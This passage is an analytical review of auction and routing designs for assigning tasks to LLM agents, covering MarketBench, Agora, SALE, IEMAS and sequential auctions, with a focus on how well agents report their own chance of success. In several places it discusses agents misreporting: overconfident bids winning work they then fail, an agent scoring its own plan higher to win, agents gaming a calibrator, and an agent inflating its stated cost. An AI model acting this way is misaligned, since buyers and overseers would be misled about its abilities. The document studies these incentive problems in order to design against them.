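| 80% on every task | $0.50 | 50% | $0.10 |
| 68% on every task | $0.94 | 6% | $0.02 |
| 100% on tasks it can do, no bid on the rest | $0 | 80% | $0.40 |

Underconfidence loses more value than overconfidence here, because the underconfident agent turns down nearly all the work. The largest loss comes from failing to distinguish tasks the agent can complete from those it can't. A perfectly calibrated agent that can't make this distinction earns a quarter of what the oracle earns.

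The published profits don't show whether overconfidence hurt Gemini. It made $0.303 per task, compared with $0.006 for GPT-5.2 and an average of $0.085 across the six models. If every failure had cost the full $2, an agent with Gemini's average forecast would have ended up between a loss of $0.05 and a gain of $0.07 per task, depending on where its pass rate fell in the range. With no penalty, it would have made about $0.39 before token costs. The profit calculation may therefore penalize failures less than the bid formula does. Another possibility is that Gemini lost mainly the auctions for tasks it would have failed, but that would take much better judgement of individual tasks than the other results suggest. The $0.303 is also hard to reconcile with Fradkin and Krishnan's statement that the oracle earns several times more than any real model, although the oracle does earn several times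 the six-model average. Until it is clear how the calculation treats failures, the figure is not evidence that overbidding was profitable.

### A live market with six bidders

Crowding out became possible in the live experiment, where the six models competed for each task. Each submitted an asking price, a probability of success and an expected completion time. The operator ranked the bids by

score = p × (utility − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost,

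where utility, the value of a finished repair, was 90 internal credits for every task. The highest positive score won. The winner had 900 seconds to produce a single patch, without a command line and without seeing any test results. If the patch failed, a different model got the second and last attempt.

To guard against overconfidence, the score uses a penalty for failure that grows with the stated probability of success, p, in proportion to 0.5 + p. But it multiplies this penalty by 1 − p, the agent's own estimate of its chance of failing. The product, (1 − p)(0.5 + p), peaks at p = 0.25 and then falls, so over the range in which the models bid, stating a higher probability reduced the expected penalty and improved the score. The larger penalty applied only after a failure, when the task had already gone to the wrong agent. Even then, it was a bookkeeping entry, and the operator paid the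 real costs of running the models.

| System | Repairs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| Market, repeated under the same conditions | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Market with a calibration prior | 28 |

The market's lead of five repairs over GPT-5.2 is weak evidence. Both systems solved 18 tasks, the market alone solved 11, GPT-5.2 alone solved 6, and neither solved 15. If the systems were equally good, the 17 tasks that only one of them solved would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 6 about a third of the time, in line with the published p-value of 0.3. The market also had an advantage unrelated to bidding. It could try a different model after a failed attempt, while the comparison run had to use GPT-5.2 again. Switching models can hide a bad allocation, because a task that first went to the wrong model still counts as a success if the next model repairs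 it.

Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router to separate the effect of bidding from the effect of having six models. They kept the models, the time limit and the retry rule. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the task and a description of the available models and picked one. Routing led to 27 completed repairs, compared with 23 in the repeated market. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the market's original lead came mainly from the variety of models. That is plausible, though the router also had the advantage of summaries of each model's reputation, while the market's score relied on the bidders' own reports about themselves.

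MarketBench attributes the drop from 29 to 23 mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won more of the work but performed poorly on it. This is the paper's most direct evidence that an overconfident bidder displaced better ones, but it explains only a single run. Gemini was also overconfident in the main benchmark, yet the first live run, which included it, produced the best result of all. Repeating the market several times with and without Gemini would show how much of the drop it caused.

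The two market runs had the same setup, so the six-repair gap between them roughly indicates how much chance affects these results. No two systems in the table differ by more than six repairs. The two market runs average 26 repairs, one fewer than the router. If the true difference between the market and the router were 8 percentage points, and they disagreed on about a third of the tasks, as the market and GPT-5.2 did, an experiment would need about 400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is consistent with the market doing worse than the router, but equally consistent with no difference.

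Better allocation may also have had little to add. With the full set of tools from the main benchmark, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks, and choosing the best model for each task would have raised this to 42. That gain of five is smaller than the difference between the two runs of the same market. Without those tools, GPT-5.2 solved 13 fewer tasks.

The test was also easy for the router, because each software issue came with a written description and a fixed set of tests. Krishnan and Fradkin's argument against routing used the very different example of a three-week conversation, and their argument for markets in that setting remains untested.

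### Telling the models about their own record

If poor self-knowledge is the problem, the simplest remedy is to tell the models how they have done. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short card before its forecast. The card listed the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated probability, how far this was too high or too low, and how much it had underestimated its token use. If at least five of the other tasks came from the same software project, the card also listed the model's record on those. It included an instruction to start from this history and depart from it where the details of the task gave reason to.

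| | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Pass rate | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.1065 | 0.0616 |
| Brier skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |
| Forecast tokens as a share of actual | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Average auction profit | $0.085 | $0.082 |

The card raised average confidence because the group had been underconfident. Gemini won less often and the OpenAI models more often, as one would expect if Gemini became less confident and they became more so. Yet average profit fell slightly, and the shortfall from the oracle narrowed only from $0.24 to $0.23.

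Brier skill helps to explain this. With the card, it was still just below zero, so the forecasts were no better than predicting the overall pass rate for every task. The card corrected most of the error in the average forecast but added little information about individual tasks. In the simple case above, an agent that knows only its average pass rate makes $0.10 per task, so correcting the average could not have brought the models close to the oracle.

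One card, for Opus 4.5 and an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows the difficulty. It reported a pass rate of 81.5% on 92 other tasks, with an average stated probability of 76.6%. On the 21 other SymPy tasks, the pass rate was 85.7% and the average stated probability only 68.0%. Both comparisons were accurate and gave Opus 4.5 reason to be more confident, but it must have failed this task. It had repaired 75 of the 92 others, and no model repaired more than 75 of the full 93 (80.6%).

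In the live market, Fradkin and Krishnan used a stricter version, the calibration prior. Each model had to start from its past pass rate minus any past overconfidence, and could go higher only if the task looked easier than average. The market then completed 28 repairs, five more than in the repeated run and one more than the router. Fradkin and Krishnan call this result suggestive, which is fair because identical runs differed by six repairs.

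Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from more accurate self-assessment. The usual correction for overconfidence is to subtract it from the stated probability, which gives the pass rate, but the prior subtracts it from the pass rate itself. If the prior used figures from the main benchmark, Gemini would have started between 58% and 68%, well below its true rate there, while models with no history of overconfidence would have started at their true rates. The rule handicapped the bidder that had caused trouble in the repeated run. The operator could have done the same by marking down Gemini's bids, without making its self-assessment any more accurate.

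### Weighting bids by the bidder's record

Fradkin and Krishnan recommend a scoring auction, in which the buyer ranks bids on price and quality together. Governments and companies use them to buy things that vary in quality, and search engines use them to sell advertising, combining each advertiser's bid with an estimate of the advertisement's relevance. For AI agents, the quality score could draw on an agent's reputation on similar tasks, how well its past forecasts matched its results, and how often an independent checker accepted its work. An unreliable agent would then have to bid a much lower price to win. *Agora* (2026) takes a related approach by learning to correct each agent's stated confidence, and strategy auctions judge the agents' plans for the task.

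How much weight the bid should get depends on what it adds to the record. Let r be an agent's past success rate, s its stated probability on the current task and m its average stated probability. The buyer can estimate the chance of success as

r + k(s − m),

where k measures how much a higher statement has meant in the past. For the "sorted, inflated" agent from the first section, a difference of 0.20 in its statements corresponded to a difference of 0.40 in its results, so k is 2 and its bids are well worth having. If an agent's statements have no connection with its results, k is zero and the buyer should go by the record alone. The scoring auction then becomes a central router that also asks for prices. MarketBench suggests that current models are closer to this case. Fradkin and Krishnan want developers to train models to assess themselves, so that the bids would be worth more.

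*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring auction that also ties payment to results. An agent bidding on a task worth V states its probability of success p and its cost c, and its score is Vp − c. The highest positive score wins. The winner receives V minus the runner-up's score if the buyer's checker accepts the work, and pays the runner-up's score if it doesn't. In one simulation with V = 20, the best agent succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 13.8 and scores 5.25, while the next best succeeds 88% of the time at a cost of 12.8 and scores 4.81.

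Suppose the second agent sincerely believes it will succeed 95% of the time. Its score rises to 6.2 and it wins. On average it then receives 0.88 × 20 − 5.25, or about 12.4, which doesn't cover its cost of 12.8. The payment rule makes the overconfident agent bear the loss, which over many tasks gives it a reason to revise its estimates, but the rule doesn't prevent the task from going to the wrong agent.

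On RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 language models, the auction offered a better balance of quality and cost than five central routers on all six tests. Most leads were small. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the auction scored 0.785 and the best router 0.783. A small trained network, rather than the language models themselves, forecast each model's success from the question, much as a central router does, so the experiment shows little about self-knowledge. It does show the value of better information about individual tasks. When Chen and colleagues mixed the true outcome into the forecasts with a weight of 10%, the MMLU score rose to 0.900. When they instead used the model's results on similar past questions, with the same weight, it rose only to 0.786.

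Fradkin and Krishnan also expect bids to become more detailed. They reran the 50 tasks with GPT-5.2 in a better-equipped setup with twice the time limit. It completed 35 and used 55 to 75 times as many tokens as the earlier runs. If higher spending raises the chance of success, an agent's bid should list its chance of success at each level of spending. Models that underestimate their token use by a factor of five cannot yet do this accurately.

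### What it costs to hold an auction

The two-agent model leaves out the resources used in bidding. In the live market, several models inspected each task before one of them won it, and some tasks went to a second model. The market used 5.82 million tokens in total, a third more than the 4.37 million that GPT-5.2 used alone. It also used more tokens per successful repair, about 201,000 compared with 182,000.

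One reader of Fradkin and Krishnan's post raised Ronald Coase's objection from "The Nature of the Firm" that finding the right price takes effort, which can exceed the benefit for a small or routine job. If preparing a bid takes 5% of the work of doing the task, collecting six bids takes 30%. The auction is worth holding only if it improves the award by more than that. The reader suggested organizing agents into "virtual firms" that assign work internally by instruction and reputation and bid only for outside contracts.

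In Chen and colleagues' auction, the buyer's own computation stays nearly constant as more models join, while the number of messages it exchanges grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders. The bids take little computation because small networks produce them. A market that relies on each agent's own judgement of the task cannot save computation this way, because the agent has to read the task before judging it.

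Another reader pointed out that an agent taking over in the middle of a long job needs the conversation so far, the intermediate results and the constraints, and that some of this gets lost in the handover. The agent that already has the context therefore has an advantage over a rival that might be slightly better at the next step. The reader proposed auctioning whole phases of work and including the cost of the handover in each bid. Reputations would also have to be specific to a version of an agent, because models change often and an old version's record may not describe the new version.

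Krishnan and Fradkin doubt that a central router can absorb the context of a long conversation, but outside bidders would need much of the same context to judge their chances, and each would have to pay to read it. Markets look most promising where agents already hold different pieces of relevant knowledge, such as access to a company's private code or experience with its systems. In MarketBench, all six bidders saw the same issue and differed only in the underlying model. Krishnan and Fradkin's advice is "probably not yet" for people deciding whether to replace their current routing rules with a market.

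## Agora: an auction run with and without calibrated bids

In MarketBench, each agent's prompt included a history card that the agent could use to adjust its own forecast. A buyer can instead correct the agents' forecasts after collecting them. Kaiji Zhou, Aleš Leonardis and Yue Feng of the University of Birmingham built this into Agora, a system they described in July 2026. They ran the auction with and without the correction, so their results show how much harm uncorrected confidence does and how much of that harm a learned correction removes.

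Agora's "auction" is a scoring rule that computes a score for each agent and assigns the task to the agent with the highest score. It involves no payments. The agents name no price, and the winner earns nothing for succeeding and loses nothing for failing, so the agents have no financial reason to exaggerate.

### From a query to an award

A language model acting as planner splits the user's query into at most four steps and records which steps depend on others. Zhou and colleagues set this limit because longer plans made it much more likely that one early mistake would spoil the later steps. Agora then merges closely connected steps, such as two that use the same data, into task units. It auctions each unit separately, so one agent may find a table in a document and another may interpret it. If a benchmark already comes in parts, Agora skips the planner.

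For each unit, Agora asks every eligible agent how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that it can do the work. In the coding version of this prompt, the agent sees up to 800 characters of task description and the header of the function it would write, and it must reply with a number alone. Agora corrects the number using past results and computes

bid = p^γ − β × C,

where p is the corrected confidence, C is the agent's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much cost matters. C combines the agent's token prices with its speed. The operator can look up both, so the agent supplies only its confidence. The default for γ is 0.5, which makes the first term the square root of p. This shrinks differences near the top of the scale. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.020 to the bid, while going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.067. The square root keeps the agents in the same order of confidence, so it can change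 the winner only when their costs differ.

Suppose agents A and B from the first section compete with β at 0.1. A's cost is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. The correction has learned that A completes 80% of such tasks and B 60%.

| Agent | Stated | Corrected | Bid from stated confidence | Bid from corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.866 − 0.050 = 0.816 | 0.894 − 0.050 = 0.844 |
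| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.949 − 0.030 = 0.919 | 0.775 − 0.030 = 0.745 |

Correcting the stated numbers changes the winner from B to A. B is cheaper, but after the correction it would win only if β were above 0.60, which is higher than in any of Agora's three standard settings. The main experiments set β at 0.001, where cost does little more than break ties.

### Learning the correction

The correction has a static part, which Agora learns in advance, and an optional online part, which it updates as results come in. To fit the static part, Zhou and colleagues gathered tasks with known answers from public benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common-sense reasoning and visual reasoning. Agora groups tasks by the similarity of their content and fits a separate correction for each group g:

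p₀ = bin(σ(w_g · φ(stated confidence) + b_g)).

Here φ converts the stated confidence into an input, and w_g and b_g are the numbers Agora fits for the group. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. Finally, binning replaces that value with the success rate of past tasks that had similar values.

The grouping follows *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024). In their example, a model gives four answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.8. The two on one topic have a 60% and a 70% chance of being correct, and the two on another topic have a 90% and a 100% chance. The average is 80%, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 15 points overconfident on the first topic and 15 points underconfident on the second. An auction that corrected only the overall average would give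 this model too much work on the first topic and too little on the second. But finer groups need more data. Manggala and colleagues suggest about 50 results per bin, so ten groups with five bins each would take 2,500 labelled results for every agent.

The online part adjusts the static estimate p₀ to

p = σ(a × logit(p₀) + d),

where logit is the inverse of σ. With a = 1 and d = 0, the estimate stays as it was. After each result that someone can check, Agora changes a and d slightly in the direction that would have made the result less surprising. If p₀ is 0.80 and the step size is 0.1, a failure lowers the next such estimate to 0.76, while a success raises it only to 0.81. Each agent needs its own a and d, because a shared adjustment would raise or lower all the bids together and leave their order unchanged.

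Before correction, the agents whose confidence Zhou and colleagues plotted succeeded less often than their stated confidence implied. The correction cut expected calibration error from 0.222 to 0.023 for grok-4-1, an xAI model, and from 0.182 to 0.100 for Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that handles images. An average error of 10 percentage points can still decide an auction between agents of similar ability.

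A correction can improve an auction even if it leaves each agent's discrimination unchanged, because it can change which agent ranks first on a task, as it did with A and B.

### Accuracy with and without calibration

Zhou and colleagues tested the auction on multi-step questions (MuSiQue), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), scientific programming (SciCode), questions about scientific papers and their figures (SPIQA), and mathematics problems with images (MathVision). Two models competed in each test. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, except on MuSiQue, where the score measures how much of the correct answer the response contains, with a penalty for extra words. GPT-4o graded the SPIQA answers, and the table uses the stricter of two pass marks.

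| Benchmark | Better single model | Random choice | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 44.1 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 54.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.1 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode | 44.2 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction scored 0.6 to 4.0 points below the better single model on four of the five benchmarks. With calibrated confidence, it outscored the better single model on all five, by 10.2 points on MuSiQue and by 0.2 to 8.7 points on the others.

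In these tests, the agents' raw confidence bids gave the buyer almost no help in choosing which agent to hire. Auctions using these bids never beat random choice by more than 2.5 points. They matched it on SciCode and did slightly worse on MathVision.

MuSiQue probably looks like an exception mainly because its questions were handled in steps. The two models scored 44.1 and 35.5 on their own, so picking one at random for each whole question should give about 40. The random router, which also handled the questions in steps, scored 50.4. Compared with that router, the raw auction added 1.0 point and the calibrated auction added 3.9.

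*Agora* warns that awarding a critical step to an overconfident but incompetent agent risks "causing the reasoning chain to collapse". Errors can compound across steps. If a query has four steps and the right agent completes each one 80% of the time, the whole query succeeds 41% of the time. Awarding one step to an agent that succeeds 60% of the time lowers this to 31%, and awarding all four steps to such agents lowers it to 13%.

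The worst result in the experiments was on MathVision, where the auction scored 4.0 points below the single model, a gap of 12 of the 304 test problems. If the two disagreed on a fifth of the problems, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This is market underperformance, since the buyer would have done better to use one model throughout. The experiment could not have produced unravelling, because the two agents earned nothing from the work and could not leave or stop investing in quality.

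A market can also score lower without failing. When Zhou and colleagues raised β on MathVision, the share of work going to the cheaper agent rose from 21.5% to 78.5% and accuracy fell from 55.3% to 51.1%, below what the better model achieves alone. The bids were calibrated throughout, and the buyer had chosen to give up accuracy for lower cost.

### Separating planning from bidding

On MMLU-Pro, Agora splits each question into steps before it holds an auction, and the splitting helps even without bids.

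| System on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 68.1% |
| Strong model with planning | 70.0% |
| Auction, raw confidence | 67.5% |
| Auction, static correction | 70.7% |
| Auction, static and online correction | 71.9% |

Planning alone is a fairer baseline than the unaided model for judging the bids. If the raw auction used the same kind of plans as the calibrated one, bidding lowered its score by 2.5 points, though it scored only 0.6 points below the unaided model. The fully calibrated auction scored 1.9 points higher than planning alone and 3.8 points higher than the unaided model.

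Even the 1.9 points depend on information a buyer may not have. The online correction learned from the true answers to the test questions, and Zhou and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound except where an automatic check, such as a unit test, is available. With the static correction alone, the auction beat planning by 0.7 points, or 14 questions out of 2,000, which could easily be luck. The choice of planner mattered more. With the weaker model as planner, the calibrated auction scored 69.1%, less than the strong model scored with planning alone.

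Results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) follow the same order but are weak evidence, because the exam has only 30 problems. Planning gave 90.0% and adding the auction gave 93.3%, a difference of one problem. The strong model alone scored 89.5%, but that figure comes from a separate evaluation by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It is probably an average over several runs, since no single run on 30 problems can produce it.

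### Self-knowledge or the buyer's records

Agora's calibrated bids combine an agent's stated confidence with what the calibrator has learned about similar tasks, and the calibrator's information alone could be enough to allocate tasks correctly. Agents X and Y from the first section both state 60% on every task. A calibrator that groups tasks by content would learn to adjust X's 60% to 90% on database tasks and 30% on interface tasks, and to do the reverse for Y. Every task would then go to the right agent, even though the agents' stated confidence never varied.

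The ablation removes the calibrator but keeps the bids. The opposite test would keep the calibrator but replace every stated confidence with the same constant. Any accuracy lost would measure what the agents' self-knowledge contributes. That self-knowledge had little room to contribute on MuSiQue, because the calibrator used only two bins. It could return at most two different values for tasks in the same group, however finely an agent graded its confidence.

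Central routers scored close to Agora on some benchmarks. On MuSiQue, a router that picks an agent by looking up the most similar past question scored 54.1, against Agora's 54.3. On SciCode, a system that starts with the cheaper model and switches to the stronger one when repeated answers disagree scored 45.4, a point above Agora.

SPIQA offers the best evidence that Agora assigns work well, because its questions are already divided into retrieval and reasoning and no planner was involved. Grok found the right material 85.4% of the time and Qwen 67.3%, while Qwen did better on strictly graded reasoning, at 48.2% against 43.4%. Agora sent 81.1% of the retrieval work to Grok and reached 56.9% on the strict measure, well above either model alone. A buyer who knew these averages could have sent all retrieval to Grok and all reasoning to Qwen without collecting any bids. Agora gave Qwen only 32%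 of the harder reasoning tasks, so it isn't clear which policy would have scored higher.

A router can also estimate success without asking the agents anything. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) chose among eight model configurations on mathematics problems in ten languages. They scored each configuration by its predicted success minus a weighted cost, much as Agora does. In their main analysis, one small model read the problem, and the router used that model's internal activity to predict every candidate's success before any candidate began to answer. The router raised the success rate by 0.7% and cut estimated costs by 13.0% compared with always using the configuration with the best average. Agora needs a short confidence call for every pair of agent and task unit. With two or three units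 per query, that means four to six calls for two agents and 40 to 60 for twenty.

### Larger markets, new agents and new tasks

Agora's two-agent tests are weak evidence about crowded auctions, where the highest bid is more likely to contain a large error. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) studied a pool of 18 models and found that those with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate on BigCodeBench. When one model had solved a task and another had not, the more confident of the two was right less than half the time. Armstrong's correction multiplies a model's stated confidence by the ratio of its recent accuracy to its recent average confidence, with separate ratios for low, middle and high stated confidence. Agent B would get a factor of 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. Compared with raw confidence, corrected confidence improved the choice of answer by 4.3 and 14.0 points on two of three coding benchmarks.

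Armstrong's models all answered before the system chose among them, and in the main experiments the correction used feedback on whether each answer was right. An auction normally provides feedback only on the winner. Suppose an unlucky start leaves agent A with a corrected confidence of 0.55, although it completes 80% of tasks, while B has an accurate 0.60. B keeps winning and succeeding 60% of the time, so its estimate stays around 0.60, and A gets no work that could raise its own. The buyer would have to give A some work despite its lower bid, or test it on tasks with known answers.

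Each new agent also needs its own record. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) evaluated predictors of agents' success on models left out of the predictors' training. The calibration gap for predicted success differed by as much as 0.213 across nine models. Adjusting for each model's overall success rate reduced that spread only to 0.165, even though all the tasks came from a single benchmark. A buyer that applied one model's correction to another could therefore introduce an error large enough to change which agent wins the task. If agents gained from winning, they might also learn to state whatever number the calibrator turned into a high bid. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem.

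Corrections also transfer poorly between tasks. Calibration raised the auction's score by only 2.1 points on SciCode, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a calibrator trained on competitive programming rather than scientific code. The gain was 10.0 points on SPIQA, where the training data included questions from the same benchmark. MuSiQue is an exception, gaining only 2.9 points although its calibrator was also trained on questions of the same kind. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models that grade answers. After a change of task, a grader can still rank answers correctly while its stated probabilities become unusable.

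When the tasks change, Zhou and colleagues advise falling back on the strongest agent, or requiring a cheaper agent to win by a larger margin before it gets the work. The first option suspends the auction, and the second reduces how often bids determine who gets the work. The auction would therefore help a buyer least on unfamiliar work, where the buyer also knows least about which agent to choose.

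## Three auctions that draw on more than the agent's own rating

Agora corrects the rating that each agent gives itself. Three other designs from 2026 use different information: a plan the agent writes, the platform's prediction of how well the agent will do, or the amount the agent will pay to take on a step of the work.

Suppose agent W completes 50% of coding tasks, charges little and claims 95% confidence every time. Agent S completes 80%, charges more and claims 80%. An auction that ranked agents by stated confidence would hire W. The three newer designs give this claim little or no weight, but other errors can still lead them to hire W.

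### A plan scored by a jury

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, describe SALE, a system they developed at Meta. Each agent reads the task and bids by writing a short step-by-step plan. SALE computes a cost C and a value V from the plan:

C = w_c × price × length

V = w_h × entropy + Σ w_j × score_j

The agent with the highest V − C gets the task. Price is what the agent charges per million tokens. Length is the number of tokens in the plan, and it is included because longer plans tend to lead to longer and more expensive runs. Entropy measures how unpredictable the plan's wording was to the model that wrote it, and SALE treats high entropy as a sign of an informative plan with little repetition. The scores are ratings from 0 to 5 given by a jury of all the competing agents, including the plan's author. The researchers set the weights,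 w, beforehand using 68 search tasks and 88 coding tasks.

The published procedure searches for weights that minimize the largest C − V among the training tasks. Unlike Agora's correction, it ignores whether the plans succeeded, although the researchers checked their design choices against accuracy. When they put all the measures on a common scale before setting the weights, the procedure gave several signs of quality a negative weight, and the auction chose cheap agents, which reduced accuracy.

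SALE doesn't require W to report its 95%. W could write the figure into its plan, where the jurors would read it, but it can influence the result more directly through its own vote. Suppose four jurors, including W, have equal weight, the plans have equal entropy, and C is 0.7 for S and 0.1 for W. If every juror gives S's plan a 4 and W's plan a 3, S wins by 3.3 to 2.9. If W instead gives its own plan a 5, that plan's average rises to 3.5 and W wins by 3.4 to 3.3.

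Alazraki and colleagues tested how much these votes matter by changing the jury. The bidders were four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 753 tasks took people between a few seconds and an hour. Prices are averages per million tokens.

| Who scores the plans | Search tasks solved | Price | Coding tasks solved | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
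| All except the author | 64.1% | $0.21 | 58.8% | $0.26 |
| The author alone | 63.2% | $0.07 | 48.7% | $0.07 |
| Nobody | 63.7% | $0.23 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| No auction, largest model does everything | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |

When each agent scored only its own plan, the auction's success rate on coding tasks was 9.7 points lower than that of the largest model working alone, though at a fifth of the price. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that smaller agents score themselves more confidently. The smaller agents' low prices would also have helped them win when scores were close.

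Leaving out the author's score also made results worse, by 3.2 points on search and 2.3 on coding. Using only the other agents' scores was little better than having no jury on search and slightly worse on coding, so the self-scores seem to add something. The scoring prompt includes the task and the plan but omits who wrote the plan and who will carry it out, so these scores are not quite self-assessments. They may help because a model is good at judging the kind of plan it writes itself. Removing them may also have made the totals harder to compare, because a different set of three jurors then rates each plan.

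W can also win the job with a persuasive plan. The jury's scores agreed closely with those of human experts on 100 plans, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, but the correlation between the jury's scores and success on the task was only 0.36. People and models may both like a plan that W can't carry out.

After the first round, SALE shows every agent cheaper than the provisional winner a set of winning and losing plans from similar past tasks, and the agent rewrites its own plan. These records show which plan won the auction, but not whether it worked. In a test on 100 tasks, the jury scored the rewritten plans about 0.3 points higher, and the largest model's share of the work fell from 35% to about 17%. On the full set of tasks, rewriting raised accuracy by about one point, so at least part of the increase in scores reflected better plans.

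### Predictions learned from results

In Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *IEMAS*, the platform makes its own estimates. It keeps a separate predictor of quality, delay and cost for each agent and updates it after every job. The inputs include the length of the request, how far the conversation has progressed, how busy the agent is, and how much of the conversation the agent has in its cache. (The cache stores computation from earlier turns, so an agent that handled the last question can answer the next one faster and more cheaply.)

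W's claim has no effect here, but the platform's prediction may be wrong. IEMAS can start a new agent on a few warm-up conversations. If the warm-up consisted of four graded tasks, W would pass all four 6% of the time, and S would fail at least two 18% of the time. An overrated W would win work, fail half of it and lose its high rating, but an underrated S could stay underrated because it would win too little work to correct its rating, as in Agora.

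The inputs include little about a task's content beyond a subject label, so the predictor may estimate an agent's average quality well without identifying which tasks suit it. Liu and colleagues report a normalized error of 0.069 for quality over 20-turn conversations. This figure probably compares averages, because individual answers are either right or wrong and much harder to predict. The platform also measured quality against the datasets' reference answers, which a real market would rarely have.

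Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, leave the estimate to each agent but don't ask its language model for it, citing MarketBench's evidence of poor self-assessment. In their system, from Google DeepMind, an agent buys an unfinished task, carries out one step and sells the result to the next agent. Whoever finishes the task collects a reward if the answer is right. A step is therefore worth

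expected resale price or final reward − cost of running the model.

A small neural network attached to each agent learns this value from what the agent earns on the steps it wins, while the language model itself doesn't change.

Suppose W and S compete for the last step of a task with a $1 reward, and running either model costs $0.02. The step is worth $0.48 to W on average and $0.78 to S. If W's network started from W's 95% confidence, it would value the step at $0.93. W could then bid $0.80, beat S and lose an average of $0.32 per task. These losses would train the network to lower its estimate until S won, but until then the buyer would get W's 50% success rate.

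In two of the tests, the network's only information about the task is a score from a central assessor, a language model that reads the goal and the work so far and rates from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be next. Each agent's network is effectively a table that converts this score into a money value. If W often gets a 9 but succeeds half the time, its network learns that a 9 is worth about $0.48, much as Agora learns what a stated 95% means for a particular agent. The network can't distinguish tasks W can do from tasks it can't if the assessor gives W a 9 on both. W's claim about its own ability could also affect the assessor's score if agents in an open market wrote their own descriptions.

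A poor learning method can produce bad bids even when the assessor is right. In the News Market test, eight publisher agents search four separate document collections for evidence, and a sales agent combines what they find into an answer. The best method, mirror descent, learns the value of a step and, separately, how far below that value to bid. It bids further below the value after a win and closer to it after a loss. The market completed 73.4% of tasks with mirror descent, compared with 40.0% with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose learning method.

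PPO compares each profit with the agent's running average. Suppose that average is $0.10 and rivals have begun to bid more. A higher bid earns nothing if it loses and perhaps $0.04 if it wins. Both results are below average, so PPO trains the agent's bidding network to bid less when it needs to bid more. A capable agent can then lose the step because its bid is too low. The PPO market took 1.85 steps per task, versus 3.12 for mirror descent, which suggests that it often stopped before gathering enough evidence. PPO worked well in a test on mathematics problems, so the failure isn't general.

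### What the payments guarantee

IEMAS collects requests in small batches and finds the assignment with the highest total value minus cost, subject to how many requests each agent can handle at once. Let W(C) be that total for the set of clients C, and let w_ij and c_ij be client j's contribution to it and the cost of serving j with agent i. Client j pays

p_j = W(C without j) − (W(C) − w_ij) + c_ij.

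The first two terms are what the other clients lose because j takes part, and the last is the cost of the service. This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard way to give clients an incentive to report honestly.

Suppose two clients want the only free place with an agent whose service costs 2. The place is worth 10 to the first client and 7 to the second, so their contributions would be 8 and 5. The first client wins, pays 5 + 2 = 7 and gains 3. Neither client can gain by lying. If the second client claimed a value of 12, for example, it would win but pay 8 + 2 = 10 for something worth 7.

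*IEMAS* promises "truthful capability reporting" in its abstract, but the theorem covers only the clients' reports of what the service is worth to them, and it assumes that agents are honest. The platform predicts quality and computes costs from token counts and prices, so agents don't report their capabilities. In the proof of budget balance, the platform pays the agent its cost, so the agent in the example could raise its stated cost from 2 to 4, still get the job and receive twice as much. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though competition from other agents might discourage it.

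Even for clients, the guarantee depends on correct predictions. The theorem assumes that clients know and report their own valuations, but the running system computes them from predicted quality and delay. Suppose success is worth 10 to a client, W costs 6, and the platform predicts that W will succeed 95% of the time when the real rate is 50%. The platform expects a gain of 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 and makes the match. If the client has no rival for the place, it pays 6 for a service worth 5 on average. A client that knew the real rate would do better to report that success was worth only 6, because the platform would then expect a loss of 0.3 and make no match.

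Gemp and colleagues compare three payment rules. Here is how each would work if the two highest bids for a step were $0.60 and $0.45.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0 |
| Second-price | $0.45 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | $0.45 | $0.45 | $0 |

Under the second-price rule, an agent that considers only the current step does best by bidding its true value, but the platform has to subsidize the seller's payment. The credit-conserving rule removes the subsidy by paying the seller less, which may not cover the seller's costs. Gemp and colleagues therefore use the first-price rule in their main tests, where agents learn to bid somewhat less than a step is worth to them.

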